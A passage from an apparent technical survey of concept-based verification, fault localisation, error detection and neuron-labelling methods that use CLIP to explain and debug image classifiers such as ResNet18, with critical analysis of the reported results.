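| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |

The total is 522. Deriving the predicates from the data saves work, but it can turn a spurious feature into a requirement. "Wet" is relevant to ships by this rule, so a classifier that recognizes ships by the water around them would do well on predicates such as wet > hairy. Mangal and colleagues expect experts to write the predicates in real use, and an expert could leave "wet" out.

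Before proving anything, they measured how often each predicate held on test pictures of its class. Low rates would suggest that the scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. With scores from CLIP's own image encoder, the rates for trucks were consistently high except for predicates involving "text", and the results for other classes were similar. Scores from ResNet18's mapped embeddings showed the same trends. Hu and colleagues also found a low rate for metallic > tail among the trucks that ResNet18 classified correctly.

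Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 is poor at identifying text in images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "text" predicates also did poorly with CLIP's own embeddings. The concept vector may be part of the problem, since the templates produce captions such as "a doodle of the text", which few people would write about a truck with a company name on its side. The uncentered scores may also contribute, because a concept with a small constant boost scores below most others on every picture. Some trucks also carry no text, which the 70% rule allows.

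### Three ways of drawing the box

For the formal check, Mangal and colleagues kept only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training pictures. In a separate check of CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. They then tried three ways of drawing the box for ResNet18:

- The widest box runs from the smallest to the largest value that each number in the embedding takes among the pictures that the model assigns to the class.
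- A narrower box uses only the pictures that the model assigns to the class correctly.
- A set of smaller boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, divides the pictures by which neurons respond to them, on the idea that the model may recognize different trucks in different ways.

The violations were largest in the widest box, smaller in the box for correct predictions and generally smallest in the small boxes. Mangal and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller regions capture more precisely where the model behaves correctly. But the box for correct predictions lies inside the widest box, so its largest violation can't be larger. Supporting their interpretation would require comparing that box with equally small boxes drawn without regard to whether the predictions were correct.

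Three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had zero violation for every specification. Each contained a single image, so its lower and upper limits were equal. A proof for such a box is no more informative than computing that image's concept scores. The other small boxes each satisfied a different set of specifications, which may indicate different kinds of truck or car.

For trucks, rectangular > patterned had the lowest violation, and wheels > colored eyes had a high one. Mangal and colleagues take this to mean that wheels > colored eyes is less likely to hold when the model predicts "truck". However, ε measures the violation at the worst point in the box, not how often the specification fails. Like all the specifications they checked, wheels > colored eyes held on more than 95% of the training pictures.

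The check of CLIP used boxes centered on the average embedding of each class, extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in every direction. The solver found a counterexample in every case. The violation grew from around 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest, even though two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2.

These boxes are also a poor approximation of real pictures. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, each would lie within 2 standard deviations of its average about 95.4% of the time, and all 512 would do so for fewer than one picture in ten billion. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, so the true share is higher, but even the largest box could leave out many pictures of the class. The box also includes combinations of values that no picture produces.

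Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as robustness proofs hold only around a single photograph, and that many violations come from meaningless points in the box. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem and in some cases also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighboring values in a layer. Keeping the differences within these limits rules out many unrealistic combinations of values. The limits are linear, so they could be added to the program for ResNet18 without making it a harder kind of problem.

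### What a proof is worth

Even for a well-chosen region, a proof about "wheels" applies only to the concept as the aligner and CLIP define it. Mangal and colleagues call the alignment faithful if some map turns the classifier's embedding of every possible image into exactly CLIP's embedding of that image. The scores from the mapped embeddings would then be identical to CLIP's. Their aligner has an R² of 0.786, so it is clearly not faithful in this sense, and two pictures show that the error can be large enough to change the class.

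One of the pictures shows a plane. CLIP classifies it correctly from its own embedding, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. CLIP's zero-shot head also predicts "ship" when given ResNet18's mapped embedding. The other picture shows a ship, which CLIP classifies correctly, but ResNet18 predicts "frog", as does the zero-shot head when given the mapped embedding.

Mangal and colleagues cite these pictures as evidence that the alignment isn't faithful. Hu and colleagues attribute the same pattern to a mistake in ResNet18's encoder, and count 61 such cases among the 145 pictures that ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right. If the encoder has represented the plane as a ship, an accurate aligner should map it to a ship, and the concept scores describe ResNet18 correctly. But if the aligner has distorted the embedding, the scores misdescribe ResNet18, and a proof about them would too. The classifications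 of one picture are compatible with both explanations, although the agreement between ResNet18's classification and the mapped one makes an encoder error more plausible.

Mangal and colleagues answer that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning the concept scores give the predicates. In their view, the alignment doesn't have to be faithful, because the scores need validating against human understanding anyway, and the scores from the mapped embeddings can be validated directly. They would not try to verify concepts that CLIP represents poorly, and they expect the scores to improve as vision-language models grow. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

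It is reasonable to separate the logical proof from the evidence for what its terms mean, as Cheng and colleagues did for their road detector. They claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that a road bends to the right and the detector misses it. Toledo and colleagues likewise warn that a verifier relying on a faulty object detector can give false guarantees.

The case study's validation is weaker than such an error rate because it tests only whether the scores fit the class. If an encoder gave every truck the same embedding, as with the ships in the previous section, "wheels" would presumably score higher than "ears" even for trucks with hidden wheels. The rule would then be easy to prove, even though the encoder had kept no information about wheels beyond what the class implies. A stricter validation would compare trucks with and without visible wheels,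 which is possible because RIVAL10 labels individual pictures.

A true predicate also doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. For the husky classifier, the rule predict(wolf) ⇒ hairy > wings would probably hold on every photograph of a wolf, because wolves are hairy, even though the classifier relies only on the snow. A proof could reveal more if its region included snowy scenes without an animal, where a snow detector would still predict "wolf". A box drawn around photographs of wolves may not include such scenes.

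## Concept heatmaps for locating faults and flagging errors at runtime

In 2025, Hu and colleagues, who had all worked on Con_spec, moved from proving strength predicates to counting how often each one holds on real images. They used the counts to find which part of ResNet18 causes its mistakes and to flag likely mistakes at runtime.

### Counting predicates

A semantic heatmap is a grid with the concepts along both sides, here the 18 attributes of RIVAL10. The cell in the row "wheels" and the column "ears" belongs to the predicate wheels > ears. It contains the share of a group of pictures for which the predicate is true, judged by the mapped ResNet18 embeddings. For a single picture, every cell is 0 or 1. A differential heatmap compares two groups by taking the size of the difference in each cell:

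D_ij = |H_ij − H′_ij|

In a toy example with three concepts, suppose ResNet18 classifies four trucks correctly. Two have the ranking wheels > tail > ears, one has wheels > ears > tail, and one has tail > wheels > ears. The model misclassifies two other trucks, with the rankings tail > wheels > ears and tail > ears > wheels.

| Predicate | Correct trucks | Misclassified trucks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
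| wheels > tail | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| wheels > ears | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tail > ears | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The largest difference is for wheels > tail. The differences are absolute values, so they don't show that tail > ears holds more often among the mistakes, while the other two predicates hold less often.

The real grid has 324 cells, but 18 of them compare a concept with itself, and the rest come in mirrored pairs such as wheels > tail and tail > wheels. That leaves 153 distinct comparisons. For a single picture, they amount to a ranking of the 18 concepts, so a drop in one concept's rank can change many cells at once.

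For the trucks that ResNet18 classifies correctly, most predicates that pair a relevant concept with an irrelevant one hold often, with the exceptions noted in the previous section. Tail > beak also holds often, although trucks have neither. If "tail" scores high on every picture, as can happen with uncentered scores, that would explain both this result and the low rate for metallic > tail.

### Blaming the encoder or the head

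The fault-location rule uses CLIP as a referee:

1. Take a picture that ResNet18 misclassifies and let CLIP classify it zero-shot. If CLIP is wrong too, set the picture aside.
2. Map ResNet18's embedding of the picture into CLIP's space and let CLIP's zero-shot head classify it again.
3. If the second answer is wrong, blame ResNet18's encoder. If it is right, blame ResNet18's head.

The reasoning is that CLIP's head can recognize the object from a good embedding, so if it fails on the mapped embedding, that embedding is probably bad. Both the encoder and the head may fail on some pictures. Hu and colleagues count these as encoder errors, because anyone who changes the encoder also has to update the head.

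ResNet18 misclassified 163 test pictures, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. The rule attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. In one of the errors attributed to the head, ResNet18 classified a ship as a dog, but CLIP's head classified the mapped embedding as a ship.

A little algebra clarifies what the rule tests. If t_k is the text embedding for class k and the aligner is Wz + b, the zero-shot head picks the class with the largest value of

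t_k · (Wz + b) = (Wᵀt_k) · z + t_k · b

This is a linear head on ResNet18's embedding z, with weights Wᵀt_k and offset t_k · b. The rule therefore tests whether a second linear head correctly classifies an image that the first one got wrong. If it does, the embedding probably contained enough information, although any two heads will disagree about some borderline images. If the second head also fails, the evidence against the encoder is weaker, because a third head might still succeed.

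### Planted faults

To validate the rule, Hu and colleagues damaged ResNet18 in known places by randomizing the weights of a few neurons, and then applied the rule to the resulting errors:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
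| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The rule attributed 91% of the errors to the right part after damage to the encoder and 98% after damage to the head. But these cases were easy, because both damaged models got about 90% of the roughly 5,000 test pictures wrong, no better than guessing among ten classes. Even the 405 head errors in the second row are about as many as expected by chance, since a meaningless embedding still matches the right class about a tenth of the time.

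The third row also gives an idea of how often the rule wrongly attributes errors to the encoder. Damage to the head does not change the mapped embeddings, so at least 101 pictures that CLIP itself classifies correctly are misclassified after mapping, with or without the damage. The undamaged ResNet18 misclassifies only 61 of them. Its head classifies the other 40 or more correctly from the same embedding, so the encoder had kept the necessary information and the second head failed to use it. Some of the 61 errors attributed to the encoder may have the same cause.

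The last two rows come from an attempt to locate faults more precisely. Hu and colleagues damaged Residual Block 3, a group of layers in the later part of ResNet18, and applied the rule twice, first treating the block as part of the encoder and then as part of the head. They expected mostly encoder errors in the first case and mostly head errors in the second. Head errors were in the majority both times, although the encoder's share fell from 28% to 10% when the block was treated as part of the head. They consider this shift promising and leave layer-by-layer location to future work.

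The algebra suggests that the first split failed because the damage changed the embedding in a way that caused ResNet18's head, but often not the second head, to make mistakes. A "head error" therefore means that a different head would fix the mistake, wherever the fault arose. This is still useful for repair, because retraining a linear head takes much less compute than retraining an encoder.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes a similar distinction for small generative vision-language models that answer questions about traffic scenes. In a "perceptual failure", the visual information needed to answer never reaches the model's last layer. In a "cognitive failure", the model has the information but still answers wrongly. To distinguish the two, the researchers created pairs of pictures that differ in one concept, such as the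 presence or orientation of an object, and tested whether a linear classifier could separate the two versions at each stage of the model. This method does not use CLIP to check the model, but it requires specially made pictures. Separability fell quickly as objects moved farther away, even when the concept was simply whether an object was present.

### Adversarial pictures

An adversarial picture contains small, deliberate changes that make a classifier fail. Hu and colleagues made such pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels, within a set limit, to increase the classifier's error. In the stronger version, called l∞, each color value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Under this attack, ResNet18 misclassified every test picture, and the rule assigned 93.27% of the errors to the encoder.

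Some of this result is unavoidable, because the classifier applies the same head to both pictures. If it gets the original right and the altered one wrong, the embedding must have changed. The rule also shows that this change usually causes errors in a second head.

The heatmaps for trucks before and after this attack differ in most of the relevant predicates, including wheels > tail and metallic > long snout. A few, such as rectangular > horns and long > ears, change by no more than 0.05, and Hu and colleagues call these robust. But a predicate could also stay the same because it holds for nearly any picture, in which case we learn little about trucks from it.

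The rule works here only because the attack targets ResNet18 and because CLIP can still recognize the altered pictures. Under natural changes, such as shifts in brightness, the CLIP model in the study was only 14.8% accurate, so it could not reliably check another model's predictions on images taken at dusk.

### Wheels and text on trucks

ResNet18 misclassified 28 of the 502 trucks in the test set. CLIP recognized 22 of these, and the rule attributed 8 of those errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. Hu and colleagues compared each group with the 474 correctly classified trucks. The average difference across all 324 cells was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They expected encoder errors to show the larger difference because the heatmap describes the encoder's output, which should be mostly sound when the head is at fault.

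Among the 72 relevant predicates, only wheels > wings and text > tail differed by more than 0.2 for head errors. Ten differed by 0.25 to 0.45 for encoder errors:

- wheels > tail, long snout, wings and patterned
- text > horns, long snout, wet and patterned
- tall > long snout
- long > tail

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model seems to be faulty specifically on pictures containing wheels or text, and suggest collecting more such pictures for retraining.

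The groups are too small to support this firmly. If a predicate holds for 80% of trucks, its share will differ from 0.8 by about 0.12 on average in a random group of 8, and by about 0.09 in a group of 14. Chance could therefore account for much of both averages and for the gap between them. A difference of 0.25 to 0.45 among eight trucks is only two to four pictures, and if "wheels" ranks low in those, all four wheel predicates change together. The low ranking may be accurate if the wheels are hidden.

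### A detector that compares concept profiles

At runtime nobody knows the true class, so the detector starts from the predicted one. For each class, it stores one heatmap of pictures correctly assigned to the class and another of pictures wrongly assigned to it. It rounds every share of at least 0.6 to 1 and the rest to 0. A new picture gets its own grid of zeros and ones, which the detector compares with both by intersection over union:

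IoU = number of cells that are 1 in both grids / number of cells that are 1 in at least one

If the new grid is more similar to the heatmap for wrong predictions, the detector flags the picture.

Suppose the two columns of shares in the toy table belong to correct and false predictions of "truck". The first column rounds to wheels > tail, wheels > ears and tail > ears. The second rounds to tail > wheels and tail > ears, leaving out wheels > ears and its reverse because both have a share of 0.5. A new picture with the ranking tail, wheels, ears has two cells in common with each heatmap. Its IoU is 2/4 with the first and 2/3 with the second, so the detector flags it. One of the four correct trucks had this ranking and would cause a false alarm.

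Hu and colleagues built the heatmaps from three quarters of the test pictures and evaluated the detector on the rest. They tried several attacks, among them FAB and FGSM, two other ways of computing the changes:

| Type of error | Flagged | Normal pictures not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, l∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, l∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, l2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
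| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of "approx. 80%" for both adversarial pictures and misclassifications. This figure is a fair summary for the three l∞ attacks, where the two columns average 79.8%, but it does not fit the l2 attack or ordinary misclassifications. The results may also be slightly optimistic, since they chose the threshold of 0.6 to maximize detection accuracy.

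The detector's failure on the l2 attack is mostly harmless, because ResNet18 remained 96.3% accurate on the attacked pictures. This attack limits the total change to a picture, measured as the length of the vector of changes, to the same 8/255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, that is about a fiftieth of a brightness step each.

The totals in the last row of the table don't match the figures for individual classes. The detector flagged between 50% and 100% of the misclassifications in each class, so the total can't be 16.3%. The total of 95.1% for correct predictions left unflagged doesn't fit either, because the class figures average 72%, with only birds above 95% and equines at just 7.7%. The class figures are themselves unreliable, since a quarter of the 163 errors is about 41 pictures, or four per class. Hu and colleagues note that the small number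 of errors made the heatmaps less precise.

By either set of figures, roughly nine in ten of the detector's alarms would be false. The held-out quarter contains about 1,200 correct predictions. With the totals, the detector would catch about 7 errors and raise 59 false alarms. With the class averages, it would catch 30 and raise about 335. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how frequent false alarms in a car keep disengaging the driving function and handing control back to the driver. Two of the monitors it tested were no better than a random one at reducing hazards.

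### Cheaper and stronger baselines

Hu and colleagues point out that CLIP could catch ResNet18's errors but is too slow to run alongside it, whereas their detector needs only the aligner and stored heatmaps. The detector is less accurate than a direct comparison with CLIP. Flagging every picture on which CLIP and ResNet18 disagree would catch at least 145 of the 163 errors, with about 42 false alarms in the whole test set.

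The aligner can also be used to flag a picture when ResNet18's head and the second head from the fault-location rule disagree, a simpler check that takes almost no extra computation. This would catch all 84 head errors, just over half of the total, with at least 40 false alarms.

The most common baseline is the classifier's own confidence, which is its highest class probability. Hu and colleagues do not compare their detector with this baseline, but *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) does so for a related method that detects CLIP's own mistakes. The method gives each class a list of K concepts, such as "humps on back" for camels, and finds the K concepts across all the lists that score highest for the picture. The method's confidence score is the share of these K concepts that belong to the predicted class.

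On ImageNet, with one CLIP model, this separated correct from wrong predictions slightly better than plain confidence did, raising the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.808. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, the share of wrong ones accepted fell from 72.9% to 69.2%.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, combine the two kinds of information. They criticize the heatmaps for becoming too large when there are many classes and therefore many concepts. With the 1,500 concepts that Canizales and colleagues started from, for example, a grid would have 2.25 million cells. CAFD stores one number per concept instead:

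failure ratio = misclassified training pictures with the concept / all training pictures with the concept

The method chooses which unlabeled pictures people should check first. For each new picture, it uses an aligner to find the ten most similar concepts, then feeds their failure ratios into a logistic regression, together with the classifier's outputs and the labels of similar training pictures. The researchers count each group of similar mistakes as one fault, so finding the same problem repeatedly does not raise the count.

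With a budget of 500 ImageNet pictures, CAFD's selection revealed about 405 distinct faults, compared with 380 for the best baseline, which uses only the class probabilities. CAFD was also ahead on two smaller datasets and at every budget tested. The failure ratios were among the most influential inputs to the regression, but the comparison does not isolate their contribution.

### Medicine, driving and aviation

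*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is the closest medical counterpart to a differential heatmap. It maps a classifier's embeddings into the space of a CLIP-like model trained on medical images and reports. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, then looks for report sentences whose embeddings point in the same direction. Unlike a differential heatmap, this keeps the sign of the difference. A language model turns the sentences into hypotheses, and each is tested by comparing the classifier's accuracy on images that score high and low for the hypothesized attribute.

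For collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the sentences mentioned chest tubes, the shortcut that Eyuboglu and colleagues used as their example. Accuracy was about 98% for patients with tubes and 31% for those without. The 31% may exaggerate the problem because the scores come from the classifier's own embeddings, so a low score for "chest tube" may partly mean that the classifier missed the disease. In a separate comparison of repair methods, a standard classifier was 60.3% accurate for patients without tubes. Retraining the head on data balanced for the suspected attributes raised this to 76.2%.

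*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes including heatmaps and the encoder-or-head rule in a larger set of tools for checking perception systems in aerospace and driving. It is an idea paper and does not test the heatmaps on such a system. Its worked example, a rover that must reach a traffic cone, uses CLIP directly and treats "cone" as present when the similarity exceeds 0.4.

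A fixed threshold like this needs calibration. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold using held-out examples and a procedure with a statistical guarantee. Its monitor for robot arms compares camera images with reference pictures rather than with words.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Hu's work, generates new pictures instead of comparing existing ones. An image generator is meant to change one feature of a scene and keep the rest. One test used the rule that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane. Changing that vehicle's color to blue, green or teal consistently led to violations. In pictures from Mars rovers, adding a dust storm made a model miss large rocks. Because the original scene had passed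 the test, such a failure is better evidence about the effect of color or dust than a difference between two groups of photographs, provided the generator changed nothing else important.

Other groups have built concept profiles without CLIP. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models rely on the same things in simulated scenes as in real ones. For each of 2,126 matched image pairs, they searched for a small pixel change that would alter the model's output, then used a segmentation model to add up how much of the change fell on roads, buildings, sky and 16 other kinds of object or surface. Buildings mattered less in simulation for both the drivable-area and the lane-line model. The results for a steering model are less certain, because in a sample of runs the search typically ended far from its target output.

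Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls for monitoring a model's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) address this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, for a model that locates a runway's corners. They learned 512 directions from the model's own embeddings and called a direction "contentful" if it was equally active in pictures from all four image sources, and "stylistic" otherwise. A monitor that uses 34 of the directions, most of them contentful, checks whether the model has found enough of the runway's features to be trusted. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. Learned directions can capture features that CLIP has no good phrase for, but they have no names, so people have to look at example pictures to work out what each one represents.

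## Describing single neurons and components in CLIP's terms

An aligner translates a classifier's whole embedding, and the resulting scores cover only the concepts on a list chosen in advance. Other researchers study individual neurons. A neuron computes a value, called its activation, either once per picture or once for each region of the picture. The values for the regions form a grid called an activation map. The researchers find the pictures that activate a neuron most and use CLIP to describe what those pictures have in common.

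### CLIP-Dissect: the best-matching word

An earlier tool, Network Dissection, compared each neuron's activation maps with pictures in which people had labeled every pixel, so it could find only the labeled concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the labels with CLIP's scores. Their method needs a network, a set of unlabeled pictures and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English:

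1. CLIP scores every picture against every word.
2. The network processes the same pictures, and the method records each neuron's average activation on each picture.
3. For each neuron, the method picks the word whose scores best match the activations.

Cosine similarity works badly in the third step, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. The best rule uses only the 100 pictures with the strongest activations. If p_i(t) is the probability that CLIP gives to word t for picture i, the word's score is

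s(t) = Σ_i log[1 − m_i(1 − p_i(t))] − log p(t)

The weight m_i falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth. If every weight were exactly 1, the sum would be the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and one picture that doesn't fit could rule out a word. The slightly smaller weights limit this effect. The last term, p(t), is the average of the same product over all neurons in the layer, so it penalizes words that fit almost any neuron.

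For example, suppose two pictures each have a weight of 1. CLIP gives "snow" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and "outdoors" 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.12 and 0.30, so "outdoors" scores higher. But if the layer's averages are 0.01 for "snow" and 0.10 for "outdoors", dividing the products by them gives 12 and 3, and the neuron gets the label "snow".

Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden neuron, so Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the final layer, where each neuron stands for a class. Choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, their method labeled 95.0% of ResNet50's final neurons correctly, compared with 15.9% when it used cosine similarity. Accuracy fell to 46.2% with pictures from CIFAR100 instead of ImageNet. In a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the method correctly labeled 58% of the 267 neurons whose class was among Network Dissection's labels, compared with 44% for Network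 Dissection.

Neurons in the final layer are an easy test because each is trained to respond to a single named class. For hidden neurons, crowd workers rated how well each label described the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. The labels averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.61 for random words.

Some of the errors would mislead anyone debugging a classifier. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably responds to blue, and "zebra" to one that probably responds to stripes. It also missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, which is the kind of feature a person debugging a classifier needs to find.

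### SemanticLens: an embedding for every component

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, give each component of a network an embedding instead of a single word. A component is usually a neuron, but it can be any unit with an activation. For component k, SemanticLens collects the n pictures that activate it most (30 for ImageNet), crops them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP embeddings:

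v_k = (1/n) Σ_i CLIP(crop of picture i)

As with the caption templates, averaging partly cancels out what varies, such as the background. The cropping uses concept relevance propagation (CRP), which works backward from an output and divides it among the components and pixels that contributed to it. SemanticLens also uses CRP to measure how much each component contributes to a prediction.

Since the component embeddings lie in CLIP's space, a user can search them by text. The match between component k and a phrase t is

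a_k(t) = cos(v_k, t) − cos(v_k, t_empty)

where t_empty is the embedding of a text that names no concept. For any one component, the second term is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase fits best. It serves as a threshold, because a component that matches the empty text better than any phrase on the list gets no label.

Dreyer and colleagues searched the neurons of ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet50 trained for longer. The closest matches for "person" included a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin, and the network used the dark-skin neuron to recognize steel drums. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text overlaid on images. More than a hundred neurons related to dogs, but no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, which suggests that more training images of these breeds might help.

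To compare two models, SemanticLens finds the most similar component in the second model for each component of the first, then averages these similarities. The result depends on which model comes first. If a small model has components only for dogs and a large one has components for dogs and ships, all of the small model's components have counterparts in the large one, but the large model's ship components have none in the small one. Comparing individual components reveals more than the average does. For example, the original ResNet50 uses the same neuron for mops and for the Komondor, a dog whose corded white coat looks like a mop, whereas ResNet50v2 has a separate neuron for the dog.

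SemanticLens's labels are no more accurate than CLIP-Dissect's. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of each concept and checked whether a neuron responded more strongly to pictures of its own label than to those of other labels. Across five networks and three vocabularies, CLIP-Dissect's best average score was 0.588 and SemanticLens's was 0.542, where higher is better. SemanticLens did slightly better on ResNets when the labels were ImageNet's class names, but clearly worse on the older VGG networks. Its advantage is that it connects the labels to predictions and to the pictures the labels are based on.

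### Auditing a class against a list

An audit compares the components that a model uses for a class with two lists of phrases, one valid and one spurious. Each component gets a score for its best match on each list and another for its relevance to the class. Ideally, every relevant component would match a valid phrase and no spurious one.

Dreyer and colleagues began with ImageNet's "ox" class. Several relevant components matched the empty text at least as well as any of the researchers' phrases, so the researchers looked at the pictures that activated those components. They found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often accompany oxen in ImageNet, and added them to the list of spurious concepts.

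They then tested whether the spurious features affect the output, using generated pictures that showed an Indian person, a cart or a palm tree but no ox. When the pictures had one of these features, the "ox" score separated them from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. When they had all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five classes for more than half of them. The features therefore raise the "ox" score, most strongly in combination, but rarely to the level of a picture with a real ox.

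In an audit of 26 more classes, every class had relevant components that matched no valid concept. The model used snow as evidence for shovels, children for screwdrivers and Black people for steel drums. The exact extent of the problem depends on the lists of valid concepts, which had only about 15 phrases per class. The list for the red fox included "running through snow", so the audit would accept a snow detector as evidence for a fox.

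### Expert criteria and a melanoma classifier

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, color, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues used the rule to audit a VGG16 network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions in ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin photographs. They turned the rule into about 70 phrases, such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". A single photograph can't show change over time, so they used "bleeding" and "crusty surface" for "evolving". Other phrases described other skin conditions and spurious features, including rulers, hair and band-aids. They computed the embeddings with WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on skin lesions.

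The network had learned some of the experts' criteria. It had components for blue-white veils and irregular streaks, both signs of melanoma, and for regular borders, a sign of a harmless lesion. But other components responded to red skin, blue band-aids and the scale bars of rulers. Red skin and band-aids counted strongly toward "not melanoma", while scale bars counted slightly more toward melanoma. The first two shortcuts fit the data, since none of the test pictures with red skin or a band-aid showed a melanoma.

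The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. In the other, they retrained the network without the affected pictures and added artificial band-aids, rulers and red tints at random to the rest. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on pictures without artifacts, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. When the researchers added artifacts to clean test pictures, the pruned network remained highly sensitive to them, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three artifacts. Removing the neurons with suspicious labels was therefore not enough, possibly because other neurons also carried information about the artifacts.

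The drop in accuracy from the tint is also unexpected, because adding redness should raise accuracy on these lesions if redness counts toward "not melanoma". But the tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have changed how the network processed the lesion itself.

Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as operating without human input. Their institute, Fraunhofer HHI, claims only that it needs "minimal human input" on its project page, *SemanticLens*. The second description is more accurate for the audits, because people have to write the lists and look at the components that match nothing on them.

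### Components of CLIP itself

CLIP may rely on unexpected features too. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined versions of CLIP whose image encoders are vision transformers. Single neurons in such encoders often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which writes an internal vector x as a short sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + error

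At most 64 of the 30,000 activations a_j are nonzero for any picture. SpLiCE also produces a short sum, but it takes its directions from words. The autoencoder learns the directions v_j from pictures, so it can include things that nobody listed. Dreyer and colleagues then named the components as in SemanticLens.

To find out what a component contributes to the similarity y between a picture and a text, one could set its activation to zero and compute y again. A faster approximation needs only the gradient:

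R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

The logit lens, a common alternative, measures only whether v_j points toward the text. In a toy case without CLIP's final layers, let x = 3v₁ + 4v₂, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and let the text be (1, 0). The similarity between x and the text is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Component | Logit lens | R | Actual change in similarity due to the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
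| v₂ | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |

v₂ lowers the similarity by turning the embedding away from the text. R captures this effect, but the logit lens treats v₂ as irrelevant. R's value for v₁ is less accurate, because a gradient describes small changes and removing v₁ is a large change. In tests on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues switched components off or on in order of their estimated importance, and R predicted the effect on the similarity better than the logit lens did.

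For one large CLIP model, the autoencoder found 17,455 components that were active on at least 20 pictures. Most had low clarity, meaning that the pictures that activated them most were rather dissimilar by CLIP's measure. Components with stronger activations tended to be clearer. Some clear components, such as those for clip art and game graphics, matched no entry in a vocabulary of about 21,000 ImageNet categories.

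The researchers then looked for components that were much more relevant than usual to a high similarity between a class name and a picture from another class. After checking the candidates by hand, they had more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- In 76 cases, the name had two meanings, like "crane".
- In 78, CLIP responded to part of a compound name, such as "Egyptian cat".
- In 57, it relied on a spurious visual feature.
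- In 21, it responded to writing in the picture.

More descriptive captions reduced errors, especially those caused by writing in the images, and larger models made fewer such errors. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings made fewer errors from ambiguous names and writing, but more from spurious features. This makes sense because a classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, while a caption doesn't depend on the dataset.

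This can be serious in skin photographs. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesionCLIP, the model also used in the earlier audit. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink background. When the researchers added red to the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, which means the classifier would miss about 20 more of every 100 melanomas. Accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Here the effect is in the direction the attribution predicts.

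To correct this, they retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the embeddings, so that redness no longer helped predict the label. After this, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. One of the two red components began to count toward melanoma, which is medically reasonable if the lesion itself is red but not if only the background is.

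### Moving activation maps into CLIP

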